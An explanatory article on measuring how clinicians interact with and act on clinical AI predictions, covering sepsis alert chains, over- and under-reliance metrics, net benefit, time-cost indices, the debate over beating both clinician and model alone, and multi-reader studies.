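# Human-in-the-loop efficiency in clinical AI: measuring how clinicians interact with and act on model predictions

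## What happens between an AI prediction and a clinician's decision

A clinical AI model uses patient data to estimate something a clinician wants to know, such as whether a spot on a scan is cancer or whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Usually a doctor or nurse reviews the model's output and makes the decision, an arrangement called human in the loop. Human-in-the-loop efficiency is how much a prediction improves the clinician's decisions relative to the time and effort it takes to use. Even an accurate prediction doesn't improve decisions if nobody opens it, and one that takes ten minutes to check may not be worth having for a two-minute decision.

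Developers mostly report how well a model performs by itself. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model doesn't flag. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers can compute all three from old records with no clinician present. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a 2026 review, argues that such measures don't show whether predictions influence decisions at all. Several of the studies it covers reported more confident clinicians or smoother workflow, but only one showed that this led to a clinically meaningful change, a reduction in unnecessary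 biopsies or excisions.

Concern about how efficiently clinicians interact with AI tools predates the current models. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, described how an independent body might audit a medical AI tool, drawing on a focus group that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization (WHO) started in 2018. They divided the audit into technical validation, clinical evaluation and regulatory assessment. The key concerns under clinical evaluation were whether the tool is useful in clinical pathways, "how cost-effective the clinician-tool interaction is", and whether the intended users benefit as intended. They also wanted auditors to check that the test patients resemble the patients the tool is for. Their short editorial makes the clinician's time and effort part of what an evaluator has to count, though it offers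 no formula for the cost-effectiveness of the interaction.

### Following a sepsis alert

*The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a review of shared health records, describes an "information value chain" in which a clinician interacts with a system, retrieves information, makes a decision and starts a process such as ordering a drug, after which the outcome may change. Each stage depends on the one before but may not lead to the next. For an AI prediction, the chain has six steps: the model produces the prediction, the clinician sees it, weighs it, makes a decision and acts, and the patient's outcome may then change. If each of the five transitions succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of predictions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would lead to a changed outcome.

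A model that predicts deterioration, from sepsis for example, has to produce a warning while clinicians still have time to act, and many warnings fail at this step. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that warn of deterioration from any cause, using 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. One was the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic's hospital record software. At the threshold for high risk, the index flagged 53.7% of the patients who went on to die on the ward or move to intensive care, with a median warning time of one hour. About three in four of the stays it flagged involved no such event. Some of these may have been successes, because response nurses at four of the seven campuses were receiving alerts during the study, and a patient whom they rescued early would count as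 a false alarm.

Someone then has to see the warning. Uptake is the share of times clinicians open or use an AI output that is available to them. A risk score on a tab that nobody opens has an uptake of zero. Hospitals can measure uptake from their computer logs, but a record that a screen was open does not prove that anyone took in what was on it.

The clinician next weighs the alert against the patient's condition. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following the model when it is wrong, for instance by starting antibiotics in a patient whose fast pulse comes from pain. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the model when it is right. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes some habits of mind behind these errors. People monitor a reliable system poorly and so miss its rare mistakes, and they check an output less carefully when it agrees with what they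 already suspect. An evaluator therefore learns little from a clinician's agreement with the model without also finding out whether the model was right.

When clinicians override an alert, they record a decision not to follow it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, another 2026 review, cites studies in which clinicians overrode more than 50% to 73% of medication alerts and became less likely to accept alerts as these grew more frequent. Poor alerts and tired clinicians can both produce a high override rate, so the rate alone does not identify the cause. Even less is known about the decision when staff do not have to record a reason. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers a year in which 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions triggered an alert that staff were free to disregard. Staff reassessed or treated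 48.4% of those patients within 24 hours. In the other cases, they may have disagreed with the alert or never looked at it.

Clinicians' decisions are also not always carried out. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a trial of automated pages about patients with suspected sepsis who were at risk of missing the care due within three hours. Staff ordered the full set of treatments for 29.6% of patients in the paging group and 21.1% of controls, but delivered it to only 22.7% and 17.1%. Paging therefore raised orders by 8.5 percentage points but delivery by only 5.6, about a third less.

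Deaths in that trial were nearly identical, at 8.4% with pages and 8.3% without. If the full treatment cut a patient's risk of death by a fifth, for example, delivering it to an extra 5.6 patients in every 100 would prevent about one death per thousand patients, far too few to detect among the 1,377 in the analysis. Clinical Trials Arena reported a similar result from a 301-patient trial of an AI tool that gives physicians feedback on sepsis care. With the tool, 82.9% of physicians met a US treatment standard, against 70.1% without it, but intensive care admissions and 30-day deaths did not change significantly. Much larger trials can detect an effect on deaths. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* describes a trial with 60,055 patients, in which researchers randomized the order in which 45 wards adopted screening.

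The further an outcome is from an AI prediction, the harder it is to tell how much the prediction contributed to it. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) therefore separate outcomes close to the prediction, such as the time until someone acts, from distant ones such as death, which depend on much else. They want hospitals to keep linked records of which output staff saw, what staff then did, and what happened to the patient. Without the first two, even a good result is hard to interpret. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, reports inpatient mortality of 1.21% after one health system made Epic's sepsis model visible to clinicians, compared with the 1.82% a statistical model predicted. Antibiotic use also fell, as did the unadjusted rate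 of sepsis. Better-targeted treatment could explain part of this, but so could a healthier mix of patients that the adjustment failed to capture.

### Where the AI enters the work

Which losses matter most depends on when the clinician sees the output. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) includes this order among its categories: the AI may come first, it may follow the human, or the human may only supervise. Hospitals commonly show AI output while the clinician reads a case, or use AI as a second check, to sort the queue, or to raise alerts.

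If a radiologist opens a mammogram and the model's marks are already on it, the radiologist never forms a separate opinion, so a single assisted reading cannot show what the AI changed. Measuring the change requires unaided readings of the same or comparable cases, so that the radiologist's performance and time per case can be compared with and without the AI.

When the model is used as a second check, the clinician commits to a judgment before seeing the model's. An evaluator can then count how many wrong judgments became right and how many right ones became wrong. The check adds time to every case because it follows a full reading, so the corrections have to be worth that time. Clinicians who know that a check is coming might also do the first reading less carefully. To detect this, the evaluator needs readings from sessions in which no AI check follows.

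Queue-sorting software changes how long each scan waits to be read, but not how it is read. If each scan takes ten minutes to read, a scan showing a brain hemorrhage in fifteenth place waits 140 minutes. Moving it to the front cuts that wait to zero and makes fourteen other patients each wait ten minutes longer, so total waiting time stays the same and the benefit comes entirely from who waits. Evaluators should therefore measure time to treatment for urgent cases, which Kirchhoff and colleagues list together with effects on the rest of the queue. Urgent patients whom the model misses may face the worst delays, because flagged cases keep moving ahead of them.

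Each alert burdens staff by interrupting their other work, especially when the alert is false. Evaluations should therefore report the number of alerts for each patient who needed help, along with the response time and override rate. They should also count patients who never trigger an alert. Edelson and colleagues warn that a tool that misses deterioration may give staff a false sense of security.

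### Why accuracy and benefit come apart

A more accurate model doesn't change clinicians' decisions if its predictions only confirm what they already know. Its AUC may have risen because it now ranks plainly ill patients more reliably, and those patients would have received antibiotics anyway. The improvement may also be one that staff don't use. In the Yale comparison, the machine learning score eCART had an AUC of 0.895, and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can calculate by hand, had an AUC of 0.829. At the moderate-risk threshold, eCART detected 83.8% of deteriorations and NEWS detected 84.2%, but eCART flagged 41,540 fewer hospital stays. That greatly reduces the work of a team that answers every alert, but makes little difference on a ward where staff have learned to ignore alerts, unless they start checking them again.

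The Epic Deterioration Index came fifth of the six scores, with an AUC of 0.808. Yet Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study in which 11 hospitals adopted the index and deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The software recalculated risk every 15 minutes and notified the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients, as soon as a patient entered the top risk category. Team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays. The hospitals had also trained their clinicians and refined how the alerts were delivered, and the researchers credit all of these changes together. Because the study compared periods before and after adoption, it cannot rule out the effect of other improvements in care. But the rise in activations shows that clinicians' behavior changed at the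 step the alert was meant to influence, which many mortality studies cannot show.

Displaying risk on a screen may achieve less. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested displays of patients' risk trajectories together with staff education, and found no improvement in outcomes. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would usually provide, because clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients into them. The result does fit the primary care review, in which AI advice helped most consistently when it led to a defined action such as a referral.

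### The dispute over the clinician as a safeguard

Hospitals and regulators often respond to worries about AI errors by pointing to clinician oversight. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes human oversight of high-risk systems as a legal obligation. Critics in two leading medical journals argued in 2026 that this oversight exists largely in name only.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a thyroid scan in which a clinician judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst but the AI marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and carrying the legal risk if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Disagreeing burdens the clinician more than agreeing does, whoever is right. They conclude that the arrangement shifts responsibility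 for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call human oversight "symbolic reassurance". They add that a single reviewer will miss harms that fall on particular groups of patients, and that continuous review is unrealistic where each clinician has a very large patient load. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, had already called reliance on human vigilance unreliable.

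*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (2026) argues that human oversight is necessary for finding errors, and that clinicians bring experience and situational awareness that AI cannot currently replace. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* cites evidence that people and AI together can make fewer errors than either automated systems or clinicians alone, but notes that human review can also introduce automation bias without making decisions more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. Patients' preference is a good reason to keep a doctor involved, but it isn't evidence that the doctor catches mistakes.

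*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI alone outperformed clinicians who had access to the same AI. Many of the participants had never used such a system, and the tasks were much narrower than clinical practice. Still, clinicians can make results worse if they wrongly reject more correct outputs than they catch errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A clinician who catches 6 of those errors but wrongly rejects 8 of the 90 correct outputs leaves 12 errors, two more than the model alone. With only 4 wrong rejections, the total would be 8, two fewer than the model alone. An evaluation therefore needs to count wrong rejections as well as the missed errors that critics tend to stress and the caught errors that defenders tend to stress.

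*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, by Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, names four conditions for review to work: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital could check most of these before installing a system. A proposal by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, which appears in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), would give clinicians limited and clearly defined roles for now, with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate some systems as independent tools for places where clinicians cannot provide constant oversight. The main measure for those systems would again be the performance of the model alone, compared with the care patients there get today.

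## Measures of what a prediction adds to a clinician's decision

Comparing the errors a clinician catches with the correct outputs the clinician rejects shows whether the clinician improves on the model. A hospital also needs to know whether clinicians decide better with the model than without it. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, define two gains, each averaged over cases. One is assisted performance minus unaided performance, and the other is assisted performance minus model-alone performance. If a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the gains are differences in accuracy.

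Suppose two clinicians and a model judge whether the patient has a disease in each of the same 1,000 cases. The clinicians give identical answers before seeing the model's, then may change their own. Each clinician adopts the model's correct answer in 90 of the 150 cases where only the model was right. But Clinician A also switches from a correct answer to the model's wrong one 20 times, and Clinician B does so 50 times.

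| Right at first | Cases | Clinician A correct with the model | Clinician B correct with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Only the clinician | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Only the model | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 840 |

Clinicians A and B are each 80% accurate unaided, and the model alone is 85% accurate. With the model, Clinician A reaches 87%, seven points better than working unaided and two points better than the model alone. Clinician B reaches 84%, four points better than working unaided but one point worse than the model alone.

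Clinician B can do better with the model than without it but still do worse than the model alone, because the two comparisons depend on different cases. B's gain over unaided work is the number of corrections B accepts from the model minus the number of mistakes B accepts from it (90 − 50 = 40). B's gain over the model is the number of its errors that B avoids minus the number of its correct answers that B rejects (50 − 60 = −10). A specialist using a weak model may show the opposite pattern, doing better than the model alone but worse than the specialist would unaided.

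When a clinician will make the decision either way, the comparison with unaided work is the right one for deciding whether to provide a model. This is usually the case where the law requires a human decision or nobody has shown that the model is safe by itself. To decide whether a clinician should stay in the loop, the right comparison is with the model alone, which matters most when the model could realistically work unsupervised. This comparison is still useful when that isn't an option, because a negative result means clinicians are discarding more good advice than bad.

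A gain over the model can take far more cases to establish. Khosravi and Huo show that the number needed grows with the variance of the difference between the two results on each case, divided by the square of the gain. By their formula, about 180 cases would give a 90% chance of confirming Clinician A's seven-point gain at a 5% error rate, but the two-point gain would need about 3,000. These figures assume independent cases with all three results recorded (assisted, unaided and model alone). In routine use a hospital sees only the assisted result and must pay to have a clinician redo the case unaided or to run the model by itself. Khosravi and Huo therefore propose redoing more of the cases whose missing result is hard to predict, and spending more on whichever comparison is harder to settle. In all six clinical settings they reanalyzed, assisted clinicians beat unaided clinicians but not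 the model, as Clinician B does.

### How often clinicians switch

Two clinicians with the same accuracy may use advice very differently, so researchers also count how often people change their minds. They mostly count cases where the person and the model disagreed at first, because reliance can't be inferred when they already agreed (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). The table applies the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) to the two clinicians.

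| Measure | Calculation | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the model ÷ all cases | 86% | 89% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 44% | 56% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final answers ÷ initial disagreements | 68% | 56% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a correct answer ÷ cases where only the model was right | 60% | 60% |
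| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct answers kept ÷ cases where only the clinician was right | 80% | 50% |

Clinician B agrees with the model more often and switches to its advice more often, so a hospital that tracked only acceptance might conclude that B uses it better. But the two clinicians have the same RAIR, meaning they accept good advice equally often, and differ only in RSR, which measures how well they resist bad advice.

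Higher scores can also mislead when people simply follow the model more often. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants used AI advice correctly in 61.8% of trials when they saw only an overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of data, with explanations. Participants followed all advice more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Their score rose because the AI was right in 75% of trials, so accepting all of its advice would have scored 75%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

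Researchers don't agree on which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight the switch fraction. Over-reliance itself has more than one definition. Some studies count every case in which the person ends up with the model's wrong answer, including those the person would have got wrong anyway. By that definition, Clinician A over-relies in 70 of the model's 150 errors, or 47%. If we count only the cases where A started with the right answer, the rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Readers can't compare over-reliance rates between studies without checking the denominator. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their typical rates may be a poor guide to doctors' rates.

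Most of these measures require the clinician's answer before seeing the model's advice. When that answer wasn't recorded, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates switching by comparing a group that saw the advice with one that didn't. If 40% of unaided clinicians disagree with the model on a case and only 30% of assisted clinicians do, the method estimates that a quarter of those who would have disagreed switched to the model's answer (10 ÷ 40). It assigns zero to cases where the assisted group disagreed more than the unaided group, so it can't show how often advice increases disagreement.

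A switching rate also depends partly on the study's design. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model three ways this could happen. People may follow a model more when they see its predictions on a larger share of their cases, less when it raises many alarms, and less after they have seen it make mistakes. Their main example is a Wisconsin trial in which a judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. If the judge kept to familiar habits because half the cases had no score, the trial would underestimate the effect of providing scores for every case. The same could happen in a hospital that shows AI output for a random half of its scans. Raji and Liu support their modeling with simulations, so the size of the effect in clinics is unknown.

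### Following too often, and following in the wrong cases

Clinicians can lose accuracy by following the model too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. Telling them how accurate the model is might correct the overall rate, but to choose the right cases they need information about when the model fails. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two losses by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

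The baseline is the score of the clinician alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. In the example, this is the model's 85%. The upper benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how reliable the clinician and the model are for such cases, and picks the better answer. If the case always contained enough information to tell which answer was right, the ideal decision-maker would err only in the 50 cases where both are wrong, and would score 95%. Combining the clinician and the model could then add at most ten points to the baseline.

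The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the clinician follows the model. It is 44% for Clinician A and 56% for Clinician B, and the ideal is 60% because the model is right in 150 of the 250 disagreements. Guo and colleagues then calculate the best score anyone could achieve at each clinician's reliance level. Clinician A follows the model 110 times. If the model were right all 110 times, A would miss only 40 of the model's correct answers and score 91%. Clinician B follows the model 140 times and could score 94% by the same calculation.

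The gap between the ideal score and this restricted score is the reliance loss, and the gap between the restricted score and the real one is the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide both by the ten points available:

- Clinician A: reliance loss (95 − 91) ÷ 10 = 0.4; discrimination loss (91 − 87) ÷ 10 = 0.4
- Clinician B: reliance loss (95 − 94) ÷ 10 = 0.1; discrimination loss (94 − 84) ÷ 10 = 1.0

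Clinician B follows the model slightly less often than the ideal, and nearly all of B's loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A supervisor who saw the 50 cases in which the model misled B might miss this and tell B to trust it less. Guo and colleagues reserve "over-reliance" for a reliance level above the ideal, so by their definition B under-relies. Most other researchers would call those 50 cases over-reliance.

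The ideal score is the hardest part to estimate. The 95% in the example is an upper limit, because a scan may not show which of two answers is right. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding which source did better in each group. A lower ideal score would shrink the ten points available and change both losses.

The method was tested on three published online experiments, none of them medical. In one, participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow it too often, but that this hurt their performance only a little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions hurt it much more. In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even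 an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing that people and AI together outperform either alone. Researchers planning a clinical study could use pilot data to check for this problem before recruiting clinicians.

### What the clinician knows that the model lacks

Assisted performance can beat the model only if the clinician contributes something the model lacks. The 100 cases in which only the clinician was right suggest such a contribution, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical test to distinguish real contributions from luck.

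The test starts from the hypothesis that doctors know nothing relevant to the outcome beyond the model's inputs X. If so, among patients with the same X, the doctor's decision Ŷ should be unrelated to the outcome Y, written Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. The researchers pair patients with the same inputs, randomly swap the two decisions within pairs, and count the errors, repeating this many times. If the real decisions produce fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled ones, doctors must be using information that isn't in X.

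Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel at three hospitals' emergency departments. Doctors decided whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score estimates risk from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. Doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% met this definition. Their decisions were correct 55% of the time, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 24%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 33%.

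Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, 44 pairs had both different decisions and different outcomes. In 42 of them, the doctor had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. Without extra information, the 44 pairs should have split about evenly, and a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The doctors therefore seem to have used information that the score leaves out, possibly including who was taking blood thinners. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed this and might have led the hospitals to replace the doctors' judgment with the score.

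Part of this result might arise because doctors can give urgent treatment more readily to a patient already in the hospital, so admission could have helped to produce the outcome that made it look correct. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by counting readmissions, and a separate specialist usually decided on treatment, but their test does not account for decisions that change outcomes. The test also works poorly when the inputs are as complex as a scan, because no two patients match. The score uses only nine facts, so a model with access to the whole medical record might already have much of what the doctors knew.

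A clinician using a model needs extra information to outperform both the clinician alone and the model alone, but having it doesn't guarantee better performance, because the clinician still has to use it in the right cases. Performance also depends on how much the model adds to what the clinician knows, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the marginal value of the AI.

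Two updates that each raise the model's accuracy from 85% to 88% look the same in a test of the model alone, but they can have different effects on a clinician's assisted accuracy. Suppose Clinician A goes on accepting good and bad advice at the same rates as before. If the 30 newly correct answers per 1,000 cases are all in cases that only the clinician used to get right, A's assisted accuracy rises from 87% to 87.6%, below the model's 88%. If they are all in cases that both used to get wrong, it rises to 88.8% and stays above the model's.

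In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure what a model's output adds to a clinician's decisions. They estimate the best result anyone could achieve using both, then subtract the best result achievable from the clinician's decisions alone. In their online experiment, people improved more with a model that added more by this measure. A hospital choosing between two models could run the same calculation on past cases if it has recorded its clinicians' unaided decisions.

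### When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm

Accuracy treats every error as equally bad, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit gives the two errors different weights. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls it the most commonly used measure of clinical utility in studies of prediction models. Its formula is:

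Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which the clinician would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the threshold using prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are then 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and each false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds.

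Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in the example have the disease. Suppose also that all 90 of the model's useful corrections remove false alarms, and that in all 20 cases where it misleads Clinician A, A misses the disease. One set of results that fits these assumptions is:

| | Disease found | False alarms | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
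| Clinician A unaided | 80 | 180 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Model alone | 60 | 110 | 0.048 | 0.023 |
| Clinician A with the model | 60 | 90 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

At the 10% threshold, Clinician A has a higher net benefit without the model, even though the model raises A's accuracy by seven points. The difference of 0.010 is equivalent to finding one more diseased patient per 100, with no extra false alarms. At the 25% threshold, where a missed disease is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the order reverses and A with the model does better than both alternatives. A does equally well with and without the model at a threshold of about 18%, because using the model makes A miss 20 more diagnoses but avoid 90 false alarms, or 4.5 for each missed diagnosis.

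Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Changing the threshold changes a model's alarms but not a clinician's yes-or-no decisions, so researchers who want the full curve for assisted clinicians have to ask them for probabilities. Thresholds also vary among doctors and patients, so a result that holds at only one threshold is weak support for a tool that many doctors will use. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the formula always counts a correct positive as 1 and changes the weight of the negatives with the threshold. Net benefits at different thresholds therefore aren't directly comparable.

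Vickers and colleagues also describe a way to subtract the burden of using a model. Clinicians state how many patients they would put through a perfect version of the test to find one true case, and the reciprocal of that number is the "test harm". If they would accept 200 extra readings, the harm is 1 ÷ 200 = 0.005, and Clinician A's advantage over unaided work at the 25% threshold would fall from 0.010 to 0.005. If they would accept only 50, the harm would be 0.020 and the model would not be worth using. Hospitals may judge the worth of a reading differently and so reach different conclusions from the same data.

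### Time per additional correct decision

A simpler measure is the extra time divided by the number of extra correct decisions. If using the model adds 20 seconds to each case, 1,000 cases take about 333 more minutes. Clinician A makes 70 more correct decisions with the model than without it, so each additional correct decision takes 4.8 extra minutes. Clinician B makes 40 more, so each takes 8.3 extra minutes.

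The result depends heavily on what assisted reading is compared with. If the comparison is with the model alone, all of the clinician's reading time counts as added time. If an unaided reading takes two minutes, an assisted one takes two minutes and 20 seconds, or 2,333 minutes for all 1,000 cases. Clinician A gets 20 more cases right than the model would, which works out to about 117 minutes per additional correct case. Clinician B spends the same time and gets ten fewer right than the model would.

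This ratio can't measure efficiency by itself. A tool that adds 2 seconds per case and yields 7 more correct decisions also takes 4.8 extra minutes per additional correct decision, though it helps a tenth as many patients as Clinician A's tool. Negative values are even harder to interpret, because a tool that saves 20 seconds per case and adds 70 correct decisions scores −4.8, and so does one that takes 20 seconds longer and loses 70. The ratio also becomes unstable when the gain is small. In a study of 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Clinician A's gain over the model would include zero, so the extra time per additional correct decision would have no upper limit.

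An average also doesn't show which cases take the extra time. If the 20 seconds come entirely from the 250 disagreements, each disagreement takes an extra 80 seconds and the other cases take none. That extra time may be worthwhile, but 20 seconds of clicking on every case probably isn't. A study should therefore report the time and the gain separately, and break down the time by whether the clinician and model agreed. The ratio is also useful when the tool adds time and clearly improves decisions.

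Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, avoid some of these problems by subtracting the cost instead of dividing by it:

Net gain = gain over the better alternative − λ × cost

λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement that the institution will accept for each unit of cost. Clinician A makes 20 fewer errors than the model, which is the better alternative. If the hospital counts only the 333 extra minutes and wants at least one error avoided for every 20 minutes, λ is 0.05 and the net gain is about 3 errors. If it wants one for every ten minutes, the net gain is about −13. Counting the full reading time makes the result negative under either rule, so a hospital has to say which costs it included as well as which λ it chose. Ferrario and colleagues suggest setting λ by internal policy, by analogy with the spending limits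 that health economists use, or by consulting staff and patients. They define the net gain only for arrangements that beat both alternatives, so it gives no figure for Clinician B, who still makes 40 more correct decisions than before.

There seems to be no agreed index that combines time and accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues write that the literature on complementarity, where a person and a model together outperform either alone, does not account for the trade-off between gain and cost. Raees and Papangelis found in their review that the common measures describe accuracy, agreement and switching, with little consensus even on those. Neither paper searched specifically for a clinical index, so one may exist in a particular specialty.

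### The dispute over beating both alternatives

Khosravi and Huo hold that a pairing of clinician and AI is worth keeping only if it outperforms both the clinician alone and the model alone. Ferrario and colleagues accept that outperforming both is good evidence that a clinician and a model work well together, but they think it is too narrow a goal to be the standard for every system.

One of their reasons is that the test is relative. A clinician and a model that both perform poorly can pass it by doing slightly better together, but no clinician can pass it with a perfect model, even though one who accepted all of that model's answers would never be wrong. The test is also pass-or-fail, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, whatever resources it took. The overall result can also hide harm to a smaller group. For example, Clinician A's 20 extra correct decisions could be 30 more among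 900 patients and 10 fewer among the other 100.

Ferrario and colleagues also note that researchers can calculate the result only after they know the right answers, so clinicians can't use it to decide whether to accept the output for the next patient. It may no longer hold after the developer updates the model or clinicians change how they use it. They therefore advise regulators not to require it by law, since developers would then aim for a relative score and might neglect the rest. They would rather developers report the size, stability and cost of any gain, along with results for subgroups, how clinicians handle disagreements, how the hospital trains them, and what happens after updates.

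Much of this criticism applies to a crude version of the test. Khosravi and Huo let a hospital set a minimum gain for each comparison, which excludes trivial improvements. An evaluator can also run the test separately for each patient group and score decisions by net benefit instead of accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI systems, argues for keeping complementarity as an explicit engineering goal, measured against the person or the model, whichever does better alone. It reports that people's errors became more like the model's when they had its help. A developer who only compared people with and without the model's help could miss this, because accuracy can rise while people stop catching the model's mistakes.

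The reply is strongest where the model could work alone. A hospital that keeps Clinician B in the loop there accepts ten more errors per 1,000 cases than the model would make, and also pays for B's time. It may have good reasons, such as wanting a person to answer for the decision or to catch rare, dangerous failures that barely affect overall accuracy. But it should state those reasons and check whether B catches such failures. Where the model can't work alone, the same result is no reason to remove it, because Clinician B's accuracy would return to 80% and 40 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer.

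## Reader studies: the same cases judged with and without AI

In a reader study, which statisticians call a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several clinicians judge the same past cases with and without AI, and researchers compare their answers with the correct diagnoses. If the researchers also run the model alone on those cases, they can measure how much better clinicians with AI perform than either unaided clinicians or the model. The design suits radiology and dermatology, where a case is mostly an image that many people can review more than once.

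### Running a reader study

Researchers first choose the cases and the readers. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the uncontroversial requirements for both. The images should come from the kind of patients who would have the test in practice. The readers should be typical of those who would interpret it, and should not know the diagnoses or how common the disease is among the cases.

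The systematic review *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* covered 51 studies, 34 of which selected cases using criteria beyond the disease in question. Eleven picked difficult cases, and four added extra patients with the disease, a practice called enrichment. Enrichment greatly reduces the number of cases a study needs when a disease is rare. If 5 in every 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, a study that needs 100 cancers would have to include 20,000 mammograms without enrichment. The median study in the review had only six readers.

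Researchers then set the reference diagnosis, the answer that counts as correct. A biopsy or several years of follow-up can settle whether a patient had cancer. Many findings on a chest X-ray have no such test, so researchers often ask a panel of experts separate from the readers (*G4 & the balanced metric family* describes this arrangement). Readers are then scored against the panel's answer even when it is mistaken, so a reader who notices something the panel missed is marked wrong.

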